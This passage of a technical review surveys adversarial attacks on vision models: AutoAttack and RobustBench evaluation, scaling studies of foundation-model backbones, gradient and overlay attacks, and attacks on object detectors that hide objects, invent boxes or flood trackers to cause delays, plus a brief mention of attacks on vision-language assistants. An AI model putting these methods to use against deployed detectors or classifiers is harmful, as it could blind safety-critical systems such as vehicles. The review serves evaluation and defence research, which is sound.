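$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$ and $p_i$ the confidence in it. If $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, every other confidence is almost 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, which leaves projected gradient descent with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a large number can cause this without changing a single label.

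Croce and Hein avoid the problem with a loss based on a ratio of scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. For one model affected by vanishing gradients, accuracy was 79.7% under an attack with the usual loss and 41.2% under one with a version of the new loss.

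The AutoAttack test suite combines four attacks. Two are forms of projected gradient descent, each with a different loss, that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The tester doesn't have to tune any settings, which removes a common source of weak tests.

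Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models that were meant to be robust. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

### Reporting the sampling error

A result from randomly chosen images has a margin of error that depends on their number. If $p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of images, the usual 95% margin is

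$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of random samples give a result within this margin of the rate for the whole population of images. The margins at a 50% success rate are as follows.

| Number of images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±19.6 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

With 25 images, roughly the number that the 2023 scattered-region study seems to have used, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. Quadrupling the number of images halves the margin of error, so going from 1,000 to 50,000 images takes 50 times as much computation and makes the result about seven times as precise.

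For robust accuracy, $n$ is the number of test images, while for attack success rate it is the number of images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. A model with 71.3% accuracy labels about 713 of 1,000 images correctly, so the margin of error is 3.7 points for attack success rate, compared with 3.1 points for robust accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. ImageNet-Patch contains 50,000 pictures, but they come from 5,000 photographs and ten patches, so treating them as 50,000 independent tests would make the margin too small. Repeating an attack on the same images doesn't reduce the margin. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 with four different random starts, its robust accuracy of 25.3% varied by only about 0.01 points, while the sampling margin for the 5,000 images they used is about 1.2 points.

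With very few images, the formula can be badly wrong. If an attack fails on all 25 test images, $p$ is zero and so is the calculated margin. But an attack that succeeds on 11% of images would still fail on all 25 about 5% of the time.

Two models tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their separate margins suggest. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, only model A is right on 40 and only model B is right on 20. Model A leads by two points, which is less than either model's margin of about three. However, the images on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference, and its margin is

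$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{40 + 20 - (40-20)^2/1{,}000}}{1{,}000} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the lead. None of these margins covers bias. A test on 50,000 badly chosen images gives a precise answer to the wrong question.

Confidence is harder to compare between models than labels are, because the same confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided comparing confidences directly for this reason. Croce and colleagues found that the confidences of robust CIFAR-10 models differed from their accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 4 points for a standard model. Most of the robust models were less confident than their accuracy justified. A 20-point drop in confidence may therefore matter more in one model than in another, even if the label stays the same in both.

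### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench applies AutoAttack under fixed rules so that results from different papers are comparable. Its main ImageNet ranking allows changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. If another attack finds more errors than AutoAttack, the site also lists the lower accuracy as the "best known" robust accuracy.

The rules exclude models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation for each image, because standard attacks often fail on such models even when they are not robust. This makes the ranking more reliable, but developers who use those methods have to arrange their own tests.

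AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules. It warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish, since an attack without gradients should rarely add much to what they achieve. In the case that prompted this warning, AutoAttack measured 18.5% robust accuracy, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes an automatic search for better combinations of attacks, instead of choosing four by hand.

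The ranking also covers a narrow range of threats: small changes spread over the whole image and, in a separate list, common corruptions. Croce and colleagues mentioned patches only as a possible addition when they described the benchmark. They state that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong because its changes are easy to detect. They attacked an ordinary network with a budget of 8/255 and trained a detector to recognise attacked images from their frequency patterns. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, AutoAttack changed the network's label for every image, but the detector missed only 4.3% of the attacked images. It missed 46% of those made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, doing little better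 than guessing.

This is a good reason to test a model together with any detector that will run beside it. It is weaker evidence that AutoAttack exaggerates the danger, since many products have no such detector and the attacks in the experiment were not designed to evade it.

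## What the measurements show across vision models

The top models on RobustBench were trained to resist attacks. Products built on the ordinary pretrained models that developers download need separate measurements, because those models lack this training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Marco Zimmerli and three colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how often simple changes to images fool 36 such models. The models range from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

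### Simple changes to images

The team chose all 24 changes, in six groups, in advance, without using any model's answers to find more damaging ones. The table gives the average attack success rate in each group for ResNet50 and for two of the four most robust models.

| Group | What changes | ResNet50 | Swinv2-L | DINOv2-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Random hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | 7.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
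| Circles | A pattern of circles at four opacities | 80.4% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Polygons | Seven patterns of nested polygons | 81.9% | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Background | The object alone, on black or on random noise | 19.7% | 24.9% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital distortion | 39.3% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 56.5% | 29.7% | 17.9% |
| Average of the six | | 47.5% | 16.8% | 10.3% |

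ResNet50 handled colour changes well, even though the hue could shift anywhere on the colour wheel, but the overlays fooled it on four pictures in five. These overlays resemble the patterns that hCaptcha, a service that keeps bots off websites, lays over its picture puzzles. Swinv2-L resisted the circle overlays better than any other model but did worse than ResNet50 when the background changed. A black background fooled Swinv2-L 8.1% of the time, and a cloudy noise pattern fooled it 36.4% of the time.

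The overall average weights each group equally, so the overlays make up a third of it. Without them, SigLIP2-SO400, a model trained on pictures paired with text, would take first place with an average of 9.2%, ahead of DINOv2-G at 10.0%. The ranking of the best models therefore depends on which changes an operator expects.

An attacker can also choose the most effective change instead of a random one. The last column of the next table gives the success rate of the single change that worked best against each model.

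| Model | Parameters | Training images | Average success | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 million | 142 million | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 142 million | 12.6% | 43.6% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 1,136 million | 22 billion | 15.6% | 65.9% |
| Swinv2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% | 47.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 428 million | 400 million | 26.5% | 78.2% |
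| PaliGemma | 2,920 million | 22 billion | 32.0% | 96.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 142 million | 32.6% | 95.0% |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 47.5% | 99.6% |
| YOLO11m-cls | 20 million | 1.2 million | 52.2% | 99.7% |
| ViT-MAE | 112 million | 1.2 million | 65.8% | 99.6% |

For every model, the most successful change was an overlay. The same overlay tended to be the most effective against all members of a model family. An attacker who knows only that a product contains some version of CLIP can therefore pick an effective overlay without querying the product.

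A model's training method is a weak predictor of its rank. Models trained with labels averaged 34.3%, models trained on images with text averaged 27.9%, and self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, averaged 28.4%. But the self-supervised group includes both the best model in the study, DINOv2-G, and the worst, ViT-MAE.

### Does scale bring robustness?

Larger models, and models trained on more images, were generally harder to fool. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted three equations to the averages, where $n$ is the number of training images and $m$ the number of parameters:

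$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} n$$

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} m$$

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} n - 12.53 \log_{10} m$$

ASR is the average attack success rate in per cent. Each coefficient is the number of percentage points by which ASR falls when the corresponding quantity grows tenfold. ASR is 3.2 points lower with ten times as many images and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. According to the first two equations, a ten-point reduction in ASR corresponds to about 1,500 times as many images or 5.6 times as many parameters.

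In the third equation, which uses both quantities, the share of data shrinks to 0.46 points while size keeps 12.5. This happens because larger models usually have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. In an ordinary fit with two variables, the part of data's effect that disappears is the part that size explains:

$$3.16 - 0.46 = 12.53 \times 0.215$$

The factor 0.215 means that a model with ten times as many training images typically had $10^{0.215}$, or about 1.6, times as many parameters. This difference in size accounts for most of the apparent benefit of more data. The team rotated the two variables into uncorrelated directions before fitting, but a linear fit that keeps both directions gives the same answer as a fit to the original variables.

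A fit over existing models cannot prove that enlarging a model makes it more robust. The large models also differ from the small ones in design, training method and choice of training images, and any of these could be the cause. The 36 models are not independent, since many belong to the same few families, and the study gives no error bars. Individual models can also lie far from the line. For example, PaliGemma has the most parameters and the most training images, but the third equation predicts 14% for it, less than half of the measured 32%.

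Pairs of models that differ in fewer respects give better evidence of the effect of training data. Two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images collected in a similar way, averaged 27.1% and 24.3%. That is an improvement of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data at a constant model size, much more than the 0.46 points in the joint fit. BEiTv2-B, a self-supervised model, improved from 25.4% to 20.1% when its fine-tuning included a larger version of ImageNet. Factors other than the number of images also matter, since two other CLIP models of the same size, each trained on 2 billion images, averaged 18.5% and 24.0%.

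The evidence on size is more consistent. With the same 2-billion-image collection, the average attack success rate was 30% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 24% for the larger ViT-L/14, close to what the fitted line predicts. Across the four DINOv2 models, all based on the same 142 million images, the rate fell from 32.6% for the smallest to 22.1%, 12.6% and 10.3% as size increased. The last step nearly quadrupled the size but lowered the rate by only 2.3 percentage points.

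Even comparisons within the DINOv2 series do not isolate the effect of model size. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy note in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* that only the largest DINOv2 model learned directly from images. Its developers produced the smaller ones by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. A small model trained from scratch might do better or worse than a distilled one.

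A larger version of the same model is probably harder to fool with simple changes to the image, at least up to a few hundred million parameters. It is uncertain how much of this is due to size and how much to the data and training that come with it.

### Everyday edits and rendered scenes

A study of ordinary image editing seems to contradict this for CLIP. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine edits, such as JPEG compression, brightness changes and blur, to four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models. They measured how far each edit moves a model's features:

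$$r = \min_c \max_k \lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ edited at strength $k$, and $f$ gives its features, scaled to length 1. The value $r$ is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the features of all the edited versions. It is 0 if the edit doesn't change the features and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions.

By this measure, the larger CLIP models were generally less robust than the smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 was more robust than the smaller one. The ETH Zurich study counted wrong labels and found the opposite for CLIP. On ImageNet-C, the success rate against the two CLIP models trained on the same 2-billion-image collection was 33.3% for ViT-B/16 and 22.0% for ViT-L/14. The two findings are compatible because a larger model's features may move further and still stay nearer to the right label than to any other. The studies also used different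 CLIP training sets. The count of wrong labels is more useful to an operator.

Within a single model, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as feature movement, $r$, rose, so a developer can use $r$ to estimate how much an edit lowers accuracy on unlabelled pictures. The losses were moderate. Averaged over a range of strengths, blur that imitates frosted glass lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 68.4% to 59.0%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 65.1%. The largest DINOv2 lost at most 4.4 points from 86.6%, under defocus blur, but it had the advantage of a last layer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which CLIP lacked.

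Testers can rarely change one property of a photographed scene and leave the rest alone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, Leinberger (2026) avoided this problem by rendering 3D models of objects from selected ImageNet classes in Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. One set of images varies the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog, and the other gives the objects uniform plastic colours.

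All models lost accuracy on the rendered images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell drastically, while DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 held up much better, which agrees with the Zurich ranking. Some of the loss may come from the artificial look of the images. But the models' ranking on the rendered images correlated strongly with their ranking on difficult real photographs, so the test seems to measure more than how models handle artificial-looking images.

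Leinberger also found that every model had trouble with objects viewed from directly above, as they would be from a drone or a ceiling camera. Fine-tuning on labelled pictures often made foundation models depend more on the background, so a product can be less robust than the backbone it started from. Scores were higher when the test accepted any label from the correct broad category, which suggests that many errors were confusions between similar objects.

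### People and models on the same overlays

The Zurich team also tested whether people can still recognise the pictures that fool models. Six participants labelled 25 Imagenette pictures at each strength of overlay, choosing from the same ten labels as the models. The polygon pattern was among the most damaging in the main study.

| | No overlay | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
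| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

Under the heavy overlay, DINOv2-B and a ResNet50 fine-tuned on similar patterns each misclassified about 13% of the pictures. People got 10 of 150 answers wrong, or about 7%. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about four points, so people are probably more accurate than DINOv2-B under this overlay. If all six people saw the same 25 pictures, the margin is wider.

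Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperformed all the models, but their figures support this only for the heavy overlay. DINOv2-B and ViT-B/16 both scored higher than the participants under the light overlay, and DINOv2-B matched them under the medium one. The models may have had an advantage, because most Imagenette pictures come from ImageNet's training set.

The test also left out DINOv2-G, the most robust model. With all 1,000 labels available, the same heavy overlay fooled it on only 18.3% of pictures, compared with 60.2% for DINOv2-B. It would probably have come much closer to the human score and might have matched it. The comparison is strong evidence of a gap between people and older or smaller models, but only weak evidence that the gap extends to the best current models, at least for overlays.

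### Gradient attacks on the same kinds of model

The changes described so far were the same for every model, whereas those in a gradient attack depend on the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight ResNet-50 models trained on the same ImageNet pictures, one with labels and seven without. It tested each model against 34 attacks, of which 18 compute a separate perturbation for every picture and 16 apply one universal pattern to all pictures.

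The model trained with labels lost 55% of its accuracy on average. MoCoV3, the best of those trained without labels, lost 46%, but DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, also lost 55%, and SwAV lost 57%. Learning without labels helped with some methods and not with others. Increasing MoCoV3's training from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data only reduced its average accuracy loss under attacks computed for each picture from 56% to 54%.

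These averages include weak attacks, such as changing a single pixel, so they don't show how badly every model did against strong ones. The supplement also covers two DINOv2 models. The next table compares them with the ResNet-50 trained on labels, using attack success rates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Simple changes, Zurich average | PGD, budget 0.25 | PGD, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
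| ResNet-50 | 47.5% | 53.7% | 99.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 32.6% | 52.2% | 99.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 22.1% | 42.5% | 99.1% |

Çağatan and colleagues do not give the unit of the budgets, but it is presumably 1/255 of the pixel range, since with far larger changes probably no model would still have got a third of its answers right. The two studies also used different ResNet-50 weights, with 80.0% and 76.1% accuracy on clean images.

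Resistance to simple changes is thus a poor predictor of resistance to gradient attacks. DINOv2-S was 15 points better than ResNet-50 against simple changes, but under projected gradient descent its lead shrank to 1.5 points at the smaller budget and disappeared at the larger one. An ordinary image file stores colour values only in whole steps, so the smaller budget is unrealistic for such a file. If the presumed unit is right, changing each colour value by the smallest amount that a file can record defeats all three models almost completely.

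Attacks can be this effective without gradients. Square Attack, which uses none, reduced accuracy to 0.3% for DINOv2-S, 2.0% for DINOv2-B and 0.9% for ResNet-50. It matters more whether the attacker adapts the change to the model. Maho and colleagues found that white-box and black-box rankings conflict, which is a further reason not to substitute one kind of test for another.

Larger models were sometimes more robust, but only against weak gradient attacks. In both the DINO and DINOv2 families, the larger of two vision transformers kept more accuracy under the smaller budget. At the larger budget, the most accurate model in the supplement, a DINO transformer with roughly four times the parameters of a ResNet-50, reached only 8.6%. A larger model did not always help. Replacing the ResNet-50 in MoCoV3 with a transformer of that size increased its average loss from 46% to 51%.

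Comparisons between transformers and ResNets on universal patterns need particular caution. One attack left all seven transformers in the supplement at exactly 0.10% accuracy, the score a model would get by giving every validation image the same label. This looks more like a fault in the attack, which was adapted from another design, than a weakness in the transformers. Another attack, designed for convolutional networks, barely affected several of the transformers. The averages for universal patterns include both attacks.

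How developers adapt a backbone can greatly change its robustness ranking. ViT-MAE came last in the Zurich study, where the team froze it and trained one new layer, which gave it only 52.3% accuracy on clean images. Çağatan and colleagues used a partly fine-tuned version that reached 83.6%. Under their attacks, it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than DINOv2-S and about the same share as DINOv2-B. Its last place in the Zurich study therefore reflects the use of a frozen backbone more than the pretraining method.

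The main study found a similar effect when the team moved its eight ResNet-50 models to other classification tasks. With a frozen backbone, a model's vulnerability on ImageNet predicted its vulnerability on the new task well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for attacks computed separately for each picture. After full fine-tuning, that correlation was only 0.12, although the correlation for universal patterns stayed at 0.88. Eight models is a small sample, but the results suggest that published backbone rankings are of little use to developers who fine-tune the whole model and worry about attacks on individual pictures, so these developers have to test the finished product.

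### Apparent exceptions among foundation models

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) did find that DINOv2 resists gradient attacks. It tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images that use CLIP, Swin or DINOv2 as a frozen backbone. Against DINOv2, neither the paper's own method nor white-box projected gradient descent succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper attributes this to the stability of the features that DINOv2 learns without labels.

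That explanation is hard to reconcile with the near-total failures of DINOv2 on ImageNet, or with the success of Pulfer and colleagues' attack on a small DINOv2. The task is a more likely reason, because a system with two possible answers has only one wrong label for an attacker to reach, while an ImageNet classifier has 999. Differences in budget or in the version of DINOv2 may also have contributed. Even so, an attack success rate of 62% would be far too high for a system meant to catch deliberate forgeries.

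Assistants that answer questions about pictures are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* tested the CLIP-based LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision against projected gradient descent attacks. Llama answered fewer questions correctly on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the perturbations were large. This may be partly because it had fewer correct answers to lose, but the result still does not support the idea that more accurate assistants are safer.

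### Small models on devices

The models that phones and small cameras can run are mostly missing from these comparisons. The smallest in the Zurich study, YOLO11m-cls, has 20 million parameters, nearly six times as many as MobileNetV2. Extending the fitted line for size down to MobileNetV2's 3.5 million parameters gives an average attack success rate of about 54%. This is a rough guess, because the line was fitted to much larger models. It may be too low, since the success rates against YOLO11m-cls and ResNet50 were 9 and 6 points higher than the line predicts.

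Direct measurements of MobileNetV2 do not suggest it is any safer. Maho and colleagues halved its accuracy with tiny changes to the images, and Farlow's team lowered its confidence considerably by adding a few small circles.

A small model can withstand simple changes better than ResNet50 does. DINOv2-S has slightly fewer parameters, but the changes' average success rate against it was 15 percentage points lower. Its developers distilled it from the largest DINOv2, which may have made it more robust, although its training pictures and design also differ from ResNet50's. The choice of pretrained model can therefore matter a good deal to a developer with a tight limit on model size. That choice offers much less protection against an attacker who picks the change, because the heaviest circle overlay still fooled DINOv2-S on 95% of pictures.

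## How attacks on object detectors differ

The only failure an attack can cause in a classifier is a wrong label. A detector can also miss an object, report one that is not there, draw a box in the wrong place or answer too late. The 2023 scattered-region study tested only classifiers, so it does not show how often small regional changes cause these other failures.

### From pixels to boxes

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the few steps that most detectors share. The backbone turns the picture into a grid of features, as in a classifier. The detector then uses these features to predict many candidate boxes, often by adjusting anchors, which are preset boxes of various shapes spread over the picture. One-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 predict boxes and labels together, while two-stage detectors such as Faster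 R-CNN first pick out promising regions and then label each one.

For each candidate box, YOLOv3 computes an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each label if it does. It multiplies the objectness score by a label's probability to get its confidence in that label. Other detectors, such as SSD, have no objectness score and treat "background" as one more label. Both kinds of detector then discard every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.25.

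Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object. To remove duplicates, the detector measures how much two boxes $A$ and $B$ overlap by their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes all boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

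Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, skip this last step of removing duplicate boxes. Their encoder uses attention, which lets each location in the image draw on information from other locations. A decoder then outputs a fixed number of predictions, and training matches each real object to exactly one of them, so the detector learns not to produce duplicates. Earlier YOLO versions relied on the removal step, but the recent YOLOv10 and YOLO26 also learn to give one box per object and skip it.

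### Aiming at a particular failure

An attacker who has a detector's weights can follow its gradients, as with a classifier, but must first choose the false output. Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), a published attack, uses projected gradient descent to move the detector's output towards a list of boxes and labels chosen by the attacker. It lowers a loss that combines errors in objectness, labels and box positions. The attacker can try to hide an object by leaving it off the list. The table shows the main options.

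| Step | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The patterns that represent objects | A mixture of errors |
| Candidate boxes | The predicted coordinates | A box in the wrong place |
| Objectness score | Lower at a real object, or higher at an empty spot | A hidden or an invented object |
| Label scores | Higher for a wrong label | A mislabelled object |
| Removal of duplicates | Higher confidence for a badly placed box | The bad box replaces the good one |
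| Removal of duplicates | Many boxes that do not overlap | A flood of false boxes, and delay |

To hide an object, an attacker has to push the scores of all the boxes predicted for it below the threshold. If the attack suppresses only the most confident box, a duplicate takes its place.

A single faint pattern can do this in many different pictures. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research institute TNO trained YOLOv3 to find military and civilian vehicles in infrared video. They used footage of vehicles 1,500 metres away to compute one pattern that changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. The pattern reduced the detector's score by an average of 89% for vehicles at seven other distances, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1%. The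 pattern worked much less well on footage from another type of camera, for which they had trained a separate detector. An attacker would need the detector's weights and a way to alter the camera's data to use the pattern.

### Slowing the system down

Some attacks are meant to slow the detector down, and may leave the correct detections in place. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation needed to remove duplicate boxes grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes. If none of $n$ boxes overlap, the detector has to compare every pair, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. The Phantom Sponges attack exploits this with a fixed pattern that makes the detector fill the picture with false boxes.

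Detectors that skip duplicate removal avoid this particular delay, but the systems around them may still be slowed. A vehicle usually passes its detections to a tracker, which matches them to objects in earlier frames and takes longer when there are more boxes. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked this step behind YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer detector RT-DETR, using driving footage and a small computer of the kind built into vehicles. The detectors' own running time changed by no more than 1%. With changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 and a common tracker, the total time per frame rose by 47% for YOLOv10, 18% for YOLO26 and 9% for RT-DETR, and no frame missed its deadline of 33 milliseconds. At 32 steps, processing with YOLOv10 took 6.9 times as long and 62% of frames were late. With another tracker, it took 13.5 times as long and every frame was late.

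How much a slower step matters depends on its share of the total. If a step normally takes a share $s$ of the time and the attack makes it $k$ times slower, the whole system takes

$$1 + s(k-1)$$

times as long. Tripling a tracker that uses 10% of the time therefore adds only 20%. An operator can also limit how many boxes the tracker accepts. In the TrackFlood experiments such a limit largely restored the speed, but it also discarded some genuine detections. The limit has to apply to the boxes that enter the slow step, because a cap on the results that leave it does not reduce the work.

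### What mean average precision can hide

Studies of detectors usually report mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box by at least a set IoU, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision for one label $c$ is the area under the curve of precision $p_c$ against recall $r$, and mAP is the mean over all $C$ labels:

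$$\text{AP}_c = \int_0^1 p_c(r)\,dr, \qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{AP}_c$$

Different failures can lower a detector's average precision by the same amount. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a set of pictures and reports no false ones, so its average precision for cars is 1. An attack that hides five of the cars lowers it to 0.5. So does an attack that makes the detector label five cars as trucks, or one that shifts five bounding boxes too far to count as correct, if the shifted boxes have lower confidence than the correct ones. For a car that has to brake, mislabeling a vehicle is a much smaller problem than missing it.

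False boxes lower average precision only if they rank above some correct detection in confidence. An attack could add hundreds of low-confidence false cars and leave average precision at 1, even if they overloaded the tracker.

In one TNO result, a pattern limited to 4 steps lowered mAP from 0.59 to 0.39, yet precision rose from 0.72 to 0.85 and recall from 0.70 to 0.72. Van Lier and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. They may have used one rule for counting correct detections when computing mAP and another for precision and recall.

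Scores from different studies are not comparable. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs covering 80 object classes, the standard mAP is an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loosely placed boxes. A detector that scores 57% on COCO can score 90% on an easier dataset at a single IoU threshold of 0.5.

### The 2026 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions. The detectors were trained on COCO and tested on images from VOC2007, an older dataset whose classes COCO also includes. One detector, DINO, is a different model from the self-supervised DINO and DINOv2 backbones.

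Two of the attacks, CAA and EBAD, are meant to change labels. CAA also adds "helper objects" that make the false label more plausible. In one example from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021), it adds a nonexistent potted plant to help get a monitor labeled as a sofa. OSFD distorts the features without targeting a particular kind of error. The fourth attack is Phantom Sponges. The next table shows the percentage of its mAP that each detector lost under the most damaging version of each attack at the team's main settings.

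| Detector | Backbone | mAP without attack | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8% | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 95.7% | 72.5% | 95.7% | 17.2% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 96.7% | 18.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 99.4% | 10.9% |
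| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

CAA and EBAD used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to compute their perturbations, so their results on those two detectors do not test transfer. Separate versions of OSFD were computed on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO served only as targets.

To tell location errors from label errors, the benchmark adds two measures. $\text{AP}_\text{loc}$ is average precision with all labels merged into one, so a wrong label does not lower it. The classification success ratio, CSR, is the share of all real objects for which the most confident well-placed box has the right label:

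$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{objects found with the right label}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

On YOLOv3, EBAD reduced $\text{AP}_\text{loc}$ by 19.5% and CSR by 51.0%, as one would expect from an attack on labels. OSFD reduced them by 93.5% and 70.2%. After OSFD, the detector still found and correctly labeled about a quarter of the objects, but $\text{AP}_\text{loc}$ was only 5.2%, so false boxes must have ranked above many of the correct ones.

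CSR divides by all real objects, so it falls when the detector misses objects as well as when it mislabels them. It therefore separates the two kinds of error less cleanly than Winter and colleagues suggest. A large fall in CSR points to wrong labels only if $\text{AP}_\text{loc}$ has fallen much less. The published CSR and $\text{AP}_\text{loc}$ figures for FCOS are also identical to those for Mask R-CNN in every column, probably because of a copying error.

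Except for Phantom Sponges, which reuses one pattern, the attacks took between 17 and 84 seconds per picture, far too slow to attack live video frame by frame on similar hardware. Many of the changes were also visible. EBAD could change each colour value by up to 30 steps, and the team reports visible artefacts at that level. Even so, DINO lost less than 5% of its score.

### Do transformer detectors resist attack?

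Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors. Their results support this for DINO but not for DETR, which is also a transformer. OSFD reduced DETR's score by about 90%, whichever detector the team used to compute the attack. CAA and EBAD also reduced DETR's score more than that of FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same type of backbone. YOLOX, another convolutional detector, resisted both attacks well.

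The backbone may matter more than the rest of the design. The benchmark's text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, but its results include a loss of 40.2% from perturbations computed on Mask R-CNN, which, like DINO, has a Swin backbone. Perturbations from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which have convolutional backbones, caused DINO losses of 27.3% and 15.4%. However, a Swin backbone alone does not protect a detector, since the YOLOv3 perturbations caused a loss of 85.5% in Mask R-CNN. DINO also has a much larger backbone and the highest accuracy of the seven detectors, and the benchmark cannot separate the effects of these factors.

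An attacker with full access can defeat DINO almost completely. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attacked the encoder, where each location $t$ in the picture collects information $v_s$ from other locations $s$:

$$o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s, \qquad \sum_s A_{ts} = 1$$

The attention weights $A_{ts}$ determine how much each location contributes. In one version, the attack perturbs the image to make the weights for locations inside detected objects as equal as possible. Each of these locations then receives nearly the same average, so the decoder can no longer identify or locate the objects. The attack does not use the detector's boxes or labels when computing the perturbation.

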